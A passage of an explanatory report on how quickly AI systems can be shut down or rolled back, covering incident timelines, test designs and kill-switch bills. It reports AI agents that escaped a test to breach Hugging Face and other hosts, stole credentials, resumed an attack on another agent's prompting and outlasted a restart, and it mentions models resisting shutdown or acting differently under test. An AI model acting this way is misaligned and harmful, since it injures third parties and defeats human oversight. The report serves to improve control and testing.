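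The pause came no more than five days after the September incident, much faster than the response to the June alert. But that interval differs from the time needed to stop the affected run, which can only be calculated by knowing when the agent first made contact, when the alert came and when the last part of the run ended. A general pause is also broader than a shutdown, and its main purpose is to prevent the next incident.

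### Which part of the response was slowest?

The incidents differ too much for an average to mean anything, but their slowest parts can be compared:

| Incident | Start of harm to detection | Detection to stop | Repair | Slowest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Almost immediate, after missed warnings | About 45 minutes | Time not given | Decision to disconnect |
| CrowdStrike | Not given separately | 78 minutes from release to withdrawal | More than 97% of all sensors online after nearly 6 days | Repair |
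| GPT-4o | About 2 days | About 1 day to begin, then 24 hours | Effects on users not measured | Detection |
| Anthropic takedown | Does not apply | Apparently the same day | Models later restored | Unclear |
| Hugging Face | More than 8 days | 5 hours 34 minutes to begin, up to 10 days to finish | Completion time not given | Detection, after a wrong decision in June |
| Medicare portal | 44 to 74 days | Not given | Government told 10 to 40 days later | Detection |
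| September training run | Not given | Not given | Wider pause within 5 days | Unclear |

In the Hugging Face case, staff began to stop the test about 205 hours after the first theft of data. Only the last 5.6 of those hours came after the alert, so stopping the test immediately would have cut the total by less than 3%. A faster off switch would have made no difference to Hugging Face, though it would have protected OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

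CrowdStrike is the clearest exception, because its engineers could withdraw the update centrally but customers had to recover their machines. An AI company could face a similar problem if it had distributed a faulty model to run on customers' computers, because withdrawing the download would not remove existing copies.

These cases are a biased sample, because people write about stops that were slow or costly, and a company that ends a faulty run in two minutes has little reason to publish it. The table therefore can't show how long a typical shutdown takes or how often one succeeds. Most of the times also come from the companies themselves, except at Knight, where a regulator investigated. The cases are still evidence that detecting a problem and deciding to stop can be slow even when the final command is quick.

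How quickly a system must be stopped depends on the harm to be prevented. The agents shared stolen credentials with one another within 26 minutes of the first breach of Hugging Face, and copied the company's private source code about 44 hours after the breach. Stopping them after one hour would have been too late to keep the credentials from spreading, but early enough to protect the source code.

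## How could AI shutdown and rollback times be tested realistically?

OpenAI has published time limits for responding to dangerous behaviour by its models, but testing is needed to show whether it can meet them. A realistic test would measure the time from the first harmful action to the last, including the time people need to notice the problem and agree to stop the model.

### What developers have published

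OpenAI announced its response time limits in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass possible problems to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects concerning activity. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the staff on call have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

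Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also describes two windows. They total an hour, and carrying out the pause takes further time. The first window opens only when the monitoring system detects something, so it leaves out any earlier harm. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) reports an even later starting point for a monitor that OpenAI used on its coding agents in March 2026, which reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their completion. If an agent did something harmful in the first minute of a six-hour session, the review could come almost six and a half hours later.

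News reports disagree about how strict the second limit is. CyberScoop reports that unresolved problems will automatically pause the work, while SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* says staff are "required" to pause it. OpenAI itself says they are "expected" to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes fully automatic shutdown for severe problems as an end goal. An automatic pause would take effect even if nobody answered the alert, whereas the present rule depends on someone acting.

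OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That claim is a reconstruction, since no such monitor was running on those tests in July. In a fairer test, someone other than the designers would choose incidents the designers had never seen and feed the records to the monitor in their original order. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI has acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure how often its monitoring of coding agents misses a problem in ordinary use.

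Outsiders can compare companies' published plans more easily than their response times. Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices for advanced AI, examined what OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and xAI had published about containing a model that tries to escape human control. It looked for six practices, including logging what AI systems do inside the company, suspending work when warnings increase and having outsiders check the controls. According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian news report, OpenAI scored highest with 3 out of 5, while Anthropic and Meta came last.

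OpenAI earned its score mainly because it had paused work after several incidents, since Guidelight found no formal public plan for future ones. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company has, and has used, a process for restricting a model's permissions, pausing its work or taking it offline. Guidelight judged only public material, so a company with a low score may still have an internal plan. Even a high score wouldn't prove that a company can stop a model quickly.

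A year before the attack, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, listed gaps in detection, decision and action. Experts did not agree on the best warning signs, and independent evaluators had checked few of the detection methods. Companies' safety frameworks gave no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Containment might also fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. The study recommended regular training exercises for developers.

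It may also be unclear who has the authority to stop a system. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to model a typical AI developer. It found a named authority for extending a model's use but none for restricting it, and stressed that companies may have such a person without saying so publicly. If staff spend ten minutes finding out who may stop the system in an emergency, those minutes are part of the response time.

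### When the clock stops

A shutdown test should keep timing until the system takes its last action, which may be long after someone presses the stop button. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026 and is still working on formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC recommends an emergency shutdown that can rapidly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly, as CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports. An organisation would have to replace "rapidly" with a specific time limit before it could test this.

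The NCSC also tells organisations to consider everything an agent could access or influence, including networks, computers, credentials and data, according to DIGIT. It gives this advice for designing a sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent works, but the same inventory is a good starting point for a shutdown test:

| What may keep acting | How it can outlast the stop | How to check |
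|---|---|---|
| Running copies | Another team has started the same model elsewhere | Compare the official list of running models with records from the computers |
| Sub-agents | An agent has passed part of its task to other agents | Have each one send a harmless signal every few seconds, and note the last |
| Credentials | A password or access key still works | Try each one again after the stop |
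| Queued tasks | A scheduler starts a job hours later | Keep watching for longer than the longest scheduled delay |
| Outside hosts | A program left on another company's computer keeps running | Trace the agent's outgoing connections and ask the host to look |

The problem in the last row has occurred in practice. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents took control of an application on Modal, another company's cloud platform, and set up a base there for later attacks. Ending the agent's run at OpenAI would not have shut down that base.

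Temporary credentials set an upper limit on one part of the delay. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC had previously recommended them, along with withdrawing extra access once a task is complete. If an agent receives a one-hour credential just before the computation ends, and the command to cancel it fails, another program could use that credential for almost an hour after the apparent shutdown.

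Testers also need records that the agents can't alter, preferably from the network and outside services, with synchronised clocks. OpenAI did not preserve about 10% of the logs of its agents' activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). If a test's records were missing the last action, the measured shutdown time would be too short.

### What can happen in 45 minutes

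Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each takes one action a minute outside the company, such as sending a message or changing a file. Staff need 10 minutes to detect a problem, 30 to decide and 5 to stop the agents. Before the shutdown is complete, the agents can take:

1,000 × 1 × (10 + 30 + 5) = 45,000 actions

This assumes that every agent continues at full speed until the end. If the agents stopped one after another at a steady rate over the last five minutes, the total would be 42,500. If staff used both of OpenAI's half-hour windows in full and again needed five minutes to stop the agents, the total would be 65,000.

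The next table compares ways of reducing the original figure.

| Change | Actions before the shutdown is complete |
|---|---:|
| No change | 45,000 |
| Stopping takes 1 minute instead of 5 | 41,000 |
| Detection takes 1 minute instead of 10 | 36,000 |
| The alert automatically slows the agents to a tenth of their speed | 18,000 |
| The alert automatically stops the agents | 15,000 |

In the last two rows, the automatic change takes effect after five minutes. Slowing the agents achieves nine-tenths of the reduction that stopping them would, and lets work continue while people investigate. A faster stop command makes much less difference.

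Carlucci and colleagues warn that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise valid control ineffective. They question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is adequate given how fast agents act. OpenAI now calls for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". These concerns lead to a proposed requirement that oversight must act faster than the system it oversees, or slow that system down. A developer could make the requirement testable by setting the largest number of outside actions it would accept before a shutdown is complete:

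agents × actions per minute × response time ≤ accepted number of actions

If the accepted number were 1,000, the company in the example would have to complete its whole response in one minute. With a 45-minute response, it would have to limit each agent to one outside action every 45 minutes, which would make most agents useless.

A more practical approach is to slow only the actions that could do serious harm. For instance, an agent could read public web pages at full speed but wait for a check before deleting a database or sending a payment. This also covers the case where a single action does all the damage, which the formula handles badly. The monitor described in OpenAI's customer guide *Misalignment monitoring* can stop a conversation but does not hold each action while reviewing it, so OpenAI tells customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

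*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic stops, like the trading halts in financial markets, for accidents such as several AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene. For a system that deliberately resists control, it prefers measures that people authorise and escalate step by step, because the system may adapt to each one. In the first minutes, staff may not know which kind of incident they are facing, so it seems sensible to automate a narrow, reversible pause and leave wider measures, such as cutting off a data centre, to people.

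### Four levels of testing

A developer could begin with cheap, safe tests and add more realistic ones as it gained confidence. The limits in this table are only examples, because real limits depend on how much time there is before serious harm occurs.

| Test | What it measures | Acceptance criterion | What it misses | When to retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Whether staff know who may stop what | Staff name a person on duty with the authority to stop the system, and someone responsible for each item in the shutdown inventory | How long anything takes in practice | Staff or responsibilities change |
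| Shutdown of a staging copy | Time from the command to the last action | Under 5 minutes in every planned run, with no later activity | Detection, decision and forgotten copies | The model, its tools or the control software changes |
| Shutdown or rollback of part of the live traffic | Time to move users, and the effect on them | 1% of users moved within 10 minutes, with no rise in errors | The load when everyone moves at once | Traffic grows by half, or the hosting changes |
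| Unannounced end-to-end test | Time from the first planted action to the last | Under 45 minutes and below the accepted number of actions | Hazards that nobody thought to plant | Any failed test or real incident, and at least every six months |

The organiser could base the tabletop exercise on a real alert, such as the one OpenAI's on-call staff received on 27 June. Participants would get only the information available at the time and say whether they would stop the run. The organiser could then call the people named in the plan to measure at least one real response time.

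Testers can use a staging copy, which is a separate copy of a service on which engineers try out changes. They can let agents create sub-agents, obtain credentials and queue tasks there, then stop everything at a random moment. They should test each way of stopping the system separately, as with the computers in a blowout preventer, and 59 independent successes would support the same claim of 95% reliability as for a diesel generator. But testers know about every copy they have started, whereas OpenAI's staff in July did not know about all of theirs.

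Testing on live traffic adds real users and real load. Testers could move 1% of users to the older version first, then 5% and then 25%, at both quiet and busy times of day. They can't just multiply the result, because if 1% of users move in one minute, all of them might also move in one minute, or the older version might be overloaded and fail. The developer should continue the steps until it has tested the largest load it is prepared to risk, and should state that load in the safety argument.

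For the unannounced test, a separate team would make an agent do something harmless that the monitor should flag, such as trying a decoy password on a decoy server. Alert responders would not know the date, and some tests would be at night or on weekends. A few observers would know about the test and could end it if it caused trouble or a real emergency began. They would record the times of the planted action, the alert, the decision to stop and the agent's last action.

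Staff who dismiss the alert fail the test, even if they do so within two minutes. The team that plants the behaviour needs to vary it, or staff and monitor designers would learn to recognise the test. Models may also behave differently under test or interfere with a shutdown, so a good result may not carry over to a real emergency.

### Does the older version still work?

A rollback can finish on time and still fail because the older version no longer works with the rest of the service. The newer version may have saved users' files in a format the older one can't read. Engineers may have changed a booking tool to expect an extra piece of information, or adjusted the safety filters to the newer model's style of answering. Knight Capital's staff had a similar problem when they restored old code without changing the orders it would receive.

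Testers could take a fixed sample of recent tasks, remove private information and run them on the older version with the current data and tools. Suppose the older version completes 970 of 1,000 tasks, down from 990 when it was last in service. If the acceptance criterion is 980, the rollback fails the test, even if the switch took only two minutes. Testers should also check which tasks failed, because 20 extra failures in writing poems matter less than 20 in processing medical records.

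Agents complicate a rollback further because they may be halfway through a task. The older model could repeat a payment the newer one already made, or follow notes the newer one left. The test should therefore include unfinished tasks and shared storage. For each unfinished task, the developer has to decide in advance whether the older model should continue it, start again or leave it to a person.

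At least two rollback times are worth measuring. The first is the time until new requests stop reaching the withdrawn version, which limits further harm. The second is the time until the older version has passed its checks under full load, which can be hours longer. A developer that reports only the first can claim a fast rollback while its service is still failing. Whoever changes a data format, tool or safety filter should arrange a retest, because any of these changes can break an older version even if that version itself hasn't changed.

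### The stand-down drill

Most tests of this kind check one system at a time, but agents can help each other. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill for agents working as a team. The organisation tells the agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can't reach any systems. According to the article, agents should have no access to an organisation's systems until they pass the drill.

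An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The model may reply that it has stopped while the harness is still carrying out its earlier commands, so the drill has to check whether the tools still work.

The more agents a shutdown drill includes, the less likely it is that all of them will stop. If each agent has a 99.9% chance of stopping, independently of the others, the chance that all 1,000 agents in a drill stop is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If each agent's chance is 99.99%, the chance that all 1,000 stop is about 90%.

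The chances are probably not independent, because agents can influence one another. In OpenAI's account of the July attack, agents waited when one of them posted a message asking the others to hold while it prepared a step. In another case, an agent complained that others were ignoring its requests to pause. A third agent had stopped because it recognised that an attack on Hugging Face was outside its task, but it continued after another agent wrote "GO" and gave it a six-minute deadline.

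A useful drill could give a team of agents decoy accounts, let them divide a task between them and then, at a random time, order them to stop. In some runs, one agent would not receive the order. In others, a planted message would tell the team to continue. The system would pass only if the harness blocked every tool and credential in every run, even for agents that tried to go on. Testers could separately record how many agents obeyed the order, to show how much the shutdown depends on the harness.

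The proposed ban on access before a successful drill is sensible for real systems, but the agents need some access during the drill or there is nothing to cut off. Decoy accounts mostly solve this. A drill that uses only decoys can't reveal whether the organisation has forgotten a real account, so a second drill with limited real access would still be useful.

A drill should also cover the restart. Gruetzemacher argues that responders must remove the threat before they relax containment, or the incident could start again. Something similar happened in July, when OpenAI's agents got out again soon after testing resumed. To test this, the organiser could leave one planted program running and see whether anyone finds it before approving the restart.

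### The costs of testing and stopping

Monitoring alone takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much as the model activity it monitors. The system covers training and tests in which the more capable models use tools, and all tool use by Astra, a newer model that may be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks.

False alarms cause further interruptions. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 runs a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, giving staff 10 false alarms a day. If they cleared nine within 30 minutes, the rule would cause one unnecessary pause a day. If a dangerous run occurred only once in 100 days, about one alert in 1,000 would be genuine. Staff who have correctly dismissed hundreds of alerts may well dismiss that one too. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the interruptions but could delay or prevent the genuine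 alert.

Planted alerts can measure how often staff wrongly dismiss alerts, because the organiser knows which ones they should not have dismissed. Too many planted alerts would tire staff and might lead them to assume that a real attack was a test. Planting one every few weeks and telling staff to treat every alert as real would probably be a reasonable start.

The disruption a pause would cause also affects how long people take to decide on one. Engineers can often resume a training run from a saved point, so an unnecessary pause sets them back some hours. A sudden shutdown could do much more harm to a hospital that uses an AI system to sort urgent messages. If the developer has a tested older version ready, staff can switch the hospital to that version, and may act sooner on an uncertain alert. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that, in much larger emergencies, decision-makers are more likely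 to authorise shutting down important infrastructure if they know that society can cope.

Staff may also hesitate because they fear blame for an unnecessary stop. New Business, apparently reprinting NCSC advice, says organisations should make sure that the people responsible for an agent have both the power and the incentive to intervene. A developer could check this by running an unannounced test on a night shift, in which a junior employee has to decide whether to stop the agent without a manager present.

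An attacker who seized the shutdown switch could cut off every customer, and in July OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's network. The switch therefore needs credentials that neither the agents nor ordinary administrator accounts can reach. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown adds protection but takes longer. In the example with 1,000 agents, waiting 10 minutes for the second person would allow another 10,000 actions.

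One compromise is to let any responder pause a single group of agents, but require two people to shut down or restart the whole service. Testers should time the response to genuine commands and also send forged ones. A switch that accepts a forged command fails the test, however quickly it stops the agents.

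## Should AI developers have to prove shutdown times before release?

In the summer of 2026, members of Congress began proposing "kill switch" laws for advanced AI. The most prominent bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their models, but it sets no limit in minutes or hours and doesn't require anyone to test the switch before an emergency.

A law on shutdown can include up to five requirements: the ability to stop a model, a time limit, a test, an independent check of the test, and a hold on release until the developer passes. Each is weak without the next. If the law required only the ability to stop a model, a developer could comply with a shutdown that takes ten days, as OpenAI's did in July. A time limit would prohibit that, but only a test can show whether the developer meets the limit. A developer that grades its own test has a reason to be lenient, so the test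 needs an independent check. Holding the release until the developer passes gives it a reason to run the test soon.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to issue rules for large AI developers. These companies would have to maintain a "technical capability" to stop a model from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model or rolling back the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

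After an incident, the Secretary could order a company to take any of the required actions. The company would then have to preserve the model and its records, notify users, and confirm that it has carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable." Read literally, the phrase sets a deadline for confirming the shutdown and only implies one for the shutdown itself. The government would verify compliance after the company confirms it, for example through an audit or inspection.

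The Secretary could write a time limit or a routine test into the rules, but the bill requires neither. It does give the department 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down models.

The bill is also lenient about broken switches. A company that corrects a "technical defect" within 30 days of discovering it has not violated the law, and the bill doesn't require the company to switch off the model in the meantime. By comparison, a nuclear plant must typically shut down if it can't repair a failed diesel generator within 72 hours.

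The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. According to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), lawmakers cited that attack in support of the bill. The text was drafted on 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain why the definition seems to leave it out. A court might decide that the test ended once the agents entered another company's systems, but it would be better to settle this in the bill.

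The bill might also fail to cover new models. It applies to models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase refers to one particular model, the bill wouldn't cover a model in the year of its release, because the company would have earned nothing from it the year before. The Secretary could change the definition and would probably need to do so.

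Even a shutdown switch that worked perfectly could be used too late if the company waited for a federal order. The bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and would require the Secretary to consult two other officials before issuing an order. In July, agents copied Hugging Face's private source code about 44 hours after the breach. The company's own decision to stop would therefore matter most, but the bill wouldn't require the company to use its switch without a government order.

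The fines might not be large enough either. The fine for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day. A company that earned $50 billion a year in revenue from its models would lose about $137 million a day by obeying, so the maximum fine would be about 15% of that loss. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably worry such a company more.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when all unfinished bills lapse. He will then join the Democratic leadership in the House, so he would be well placed to reintroduce it.

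### Two other bills in Congress

On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, a fellow Republican, blocked it. Kennedy said the bill would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and that the company, not the government, would decide when to use it (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). He did not mention a time limit or a test.

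Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay. He also told Fox News that there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to do anything (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). The bill's prospects therefore look poor.

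The Stop Rogue AI Act focuses on organisations that use AI agents. According to its sponsors' summary, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for finding every agent on a network, verifying who built it, monitoring it and revoking its access "at any time". Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. Finding every agent would help with shutdown, because staff can't stop an agent they don't know about. But "at any time" refers to when someone may revoke access, and doesn't specify how long the agent can keep that access after the command is given.

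Sources disagree on whether and when the bill was introduced. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler were introducing it on 3 September, while Gottheimer's office gave the date as 9 September. A week later, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills that had not been formally introduced.

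### California's changing approach

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. According to the legislature's digest of the bill, a developer would have needed the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train a large model. The bill also would have required yearly outside audits from 2026, but it did not define "promptly" in minutes.

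Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no such shutdown requirement. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report certain critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, according to the Governor of California (2026).

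Newsom returned to the subject in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, when he issued an executive order that convened experts and asked them, among other things, how to make sure that dangerous models could be shut down. He also ordered state agencies to speed up work on two new laws, one on independent organisations that assess AI systems and the other on a register of AI auditors. If California later requires shutdown tests, it will already have a way to approve the people who run them.

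The state published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the report's recommendations. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would need "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

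This goes further than the federal bill because it calls for verification before an emergency. But "verified" could mean anything from reading the protocol to timing an unannounced end-to-end test. California should define the word in any law it bases on the report. Otherwise, inspectors could approve plans from the paperwork alone, as they did at Camp Mystic.

Federal law could also limit what California may require. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would create an office to license independent assessors and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas including outside audits. According to Broadband Breakfast, Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor, published a revised outline on 19 November that would keep state laws that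 protect people better. Lieu is drafting a bill on testing and audits that would also let states go further.

### Proposals for a hold

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, under which the Department of Energy would run an evaluation programme. Developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A shutdown test would fit into such a programme, although the bill is about the risks of advanced models in general.

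Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much longer delay. According to his office, his Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running. It would also ban systems with dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". Developers could not release such a system just by proving its shutdown time, because a successful shutdown in the past is poor evidence that shutdown will work on a system that can learn to defeat it.

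### Two European rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include some that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The "safe state" wording is useful because it covers the system's condition after it stops. But the article sets no time limit, and for most of these systems the provider itself assesses compliance before selling the product.

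The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. These rules cover particular uses of AI, so a general-purpose model is not subject to Article 14 just because it is powerful.

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading are a better model for a shutdown test. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". The firm has to test its trading systems before it deploys or substantially updates them. Each year it must check that its systems and controls, including the kill functionality, can withstand stress. One of the tests is whether the systems can handle twice the highest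 number of messages from the previous six months.

The annual test addresses a problem that also affects AI, which is that a switch may work on a quiet day and fail under heavy load. The firm conducts the test itself, and its internal auditors check the report. The rule also defines stopping narrowly, as cancelling unexecuted orders. That would have stopped Knight Capital from making more trades, but would have left it with the billions of dollars in shares it had already bought by mistake.

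The following table compares the rules and proposals that deal with stopping a system:

| Law or proposal | Ability to stop | Time limit | Test of the stop | Independent check | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Required | "As soon as practicable", after an order | None required | After an order | None |
| AI Emergency Button Act, as Kennedy describes it | Required | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | No sale without a switch |
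| Stop Rogue AI Act, as its sponsors describe it | Standards for revoking agents' access | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Required | "Promptly" | None specified | Yearly audit | Before training |
| California's 2026 recommendations | Shutdown protocol | "Immediate", after a state order | Protocol must be "verified" | At every stage | Not specified |
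| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Required for high-risk systems | None | Part of the assessment before sale | Mostly self-assessment | Before sale |
| EU trading rules | Required | "Immediately" | Yearly, under stress | Internal audit | Before deployment or a major update |

### The case for proof before release

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that no law guarantees that developers can shut down a malfunctioning system, as one supporter says in the Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that allow cars to go fast. He expects developers with good controls to release products sooner and win more customers. His argument supports having shutdown controls, but customers would also want to know how long a shutdown takes.

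Shutdown times are easiest to prove before release, when no hospital or bank depends on the model and testers can stop it abruptly without hurting anyone. After release, every test risks interrupting service, and managers have more and more reason to postpone testing. A postponed test can also become more dangerous, as happened at Chernobyl.

Testers can also repeat a software shutdown much more often than a diesel start. If each trial on a separate test copy takes an hour, including the restart, the 59 successes needed to claim 95% reliability take about two and a half days. The same number would take about 30 years for a diesel tested every 184 days. Claiming 99% reliability for the software shutdown would take about 12 and a half days.

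This makes it hard to argue that timing the stop command would be too expensive for a company that spends $100 million on training. Those trials would leave out detection and decision, which were the slowest parts in most of the incidents with usable times. A developer could measure detection and decision with a few unannounced tests before release, but there would be too few tests to support a strong statistical claim. The law could require the developer to report these results separately from the stop command's times, so that regulators can see if the decision was slow even when the command was fast.

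### The case for a capability now and tests later

There is not yet an agreed way to run a realistic shutdown test, or an agreed limit on how long a shutdown may take. A single legal limit could be far too loose for an agent that attacks computers and needlessly strict for one that drafts letters. Developers would also design their controls to pass the test. If it measured only how long the stop command takes, they might spend money cutting a shutdown from five seconds to one while the monitoring that triggers it stayed slow.

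The *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted in the *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a California committee's analysis of SB 53, says that measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. Requiring a shutdown capability first is a reasonable compromise. Developers would start building the controls, and regulators could learn from voluntary standards and real incidents before setting time limits.

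Frequent updates are another reason to be careful about requiring this proof. If every update had to wait two and a half days for 59 trials, a developer with weekly updates would spend more than a third of its time waiting. It might bundle changes into fewer, larger updates, which are harder to check and undo. It might also delay an urgent security fix.

These are good arguments against one universal limit and against a full retest after every change, but they don't justify letting a developer claim a shutdown capability it has never tried. A regulator can ask each developer to state its response time, explain why it is fast enough and demonstrate it, without first setting a limit for the whole industry. If tests are to come later, the law also needs to set a deadline. Even then, they could easily be late. The FAA's study of aircraft evacuations is overdue, although Congress set a date for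 it.

### Can a switch work at all?

Some critics doubt that a shutdown switch could stop a determined model or criminal. Marlin, a commentator quoted by Computer Weekly, says people can run open or foreign copies "no US order can reach". If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone with enough computing power can run the model, and the developer can't recall those copies.

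A developer could not truthfully claim a maximum shutdown time for a model with published weights, because none exists. The developer would have to show that the model was safe enough without a shutdown, and base the decision to publish the weights on that evidence. A law that required proof of shutdown for every model would therefore effectively ban publishing the weights of the models it covered. Lawmakers may want such a ban, but they should debate it openly. SB 1047 avoided the problem by limiting its "full shutdown" requirement to training and to copies under the developer's control.

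Hosting by other companies creates a less extreme version of the same problem. A developer may sell its model through several cloud companies, and a full shutdown takes as long as the slowest of them takes. The developer can solve this through contracts and joint tests. Without these, it should claim a shutdown time only for its own computers.

Marlin also warns that a false alarm could shut down something critical, and that criminals might steal the switch, forge an order or demand a ransom. TechRepublic raises similar concerns about businesses that depend on a model. These serious risks are a reason to test the switch together with a replacement service. A developer that has never tried a shutdown does not know how long it takes or what else would fail.

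Models may also resist shutdown. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. A shutdown test therefore has to cut off the model's tools and credentials from outside, as in the stand-down drill. Such a test can cover only the kinds of resistance that testers think of.

These doubts limit what a successful test can prove, but the switch is still useful. In July, most of the activity depended on computers that OpenAI could reach, and an earlier stop would have prevented much of the harm. The developer should state in its claim which copies the switch covers, so that nobody mistakes shutting down hosted copies for control over all of them.

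### Who may order a stop?

A working shutdown switch may go unused because nobody has clear legal authority to order its use. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the June order against Anthropic's models relied on Commerce Department export controls. Governments wrote those controls to keep technology from foreigners, so they are a poor fit for a runaway agent inside an American company's own test, whatever the nationality of the staff.

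The AI Kill Switch Act would create a more direct power to order shutdowns. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours and could later go to court, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Requiring companies to obey first suits an emergency, because a mistaken shutdown can usually be reversed, unlike a completed attack.

If all the current proposals passed, the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Commerce and the state of California could each order a company to stop. A company that received conflicting orders might lose hours working out which to follow. A government that wants companies to prove their response times should also measure its own, for example through an exercise that times how long officials need to receive a report, consult one another and issue an order to the right person.

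### How far the comparison with nuclear plants goes

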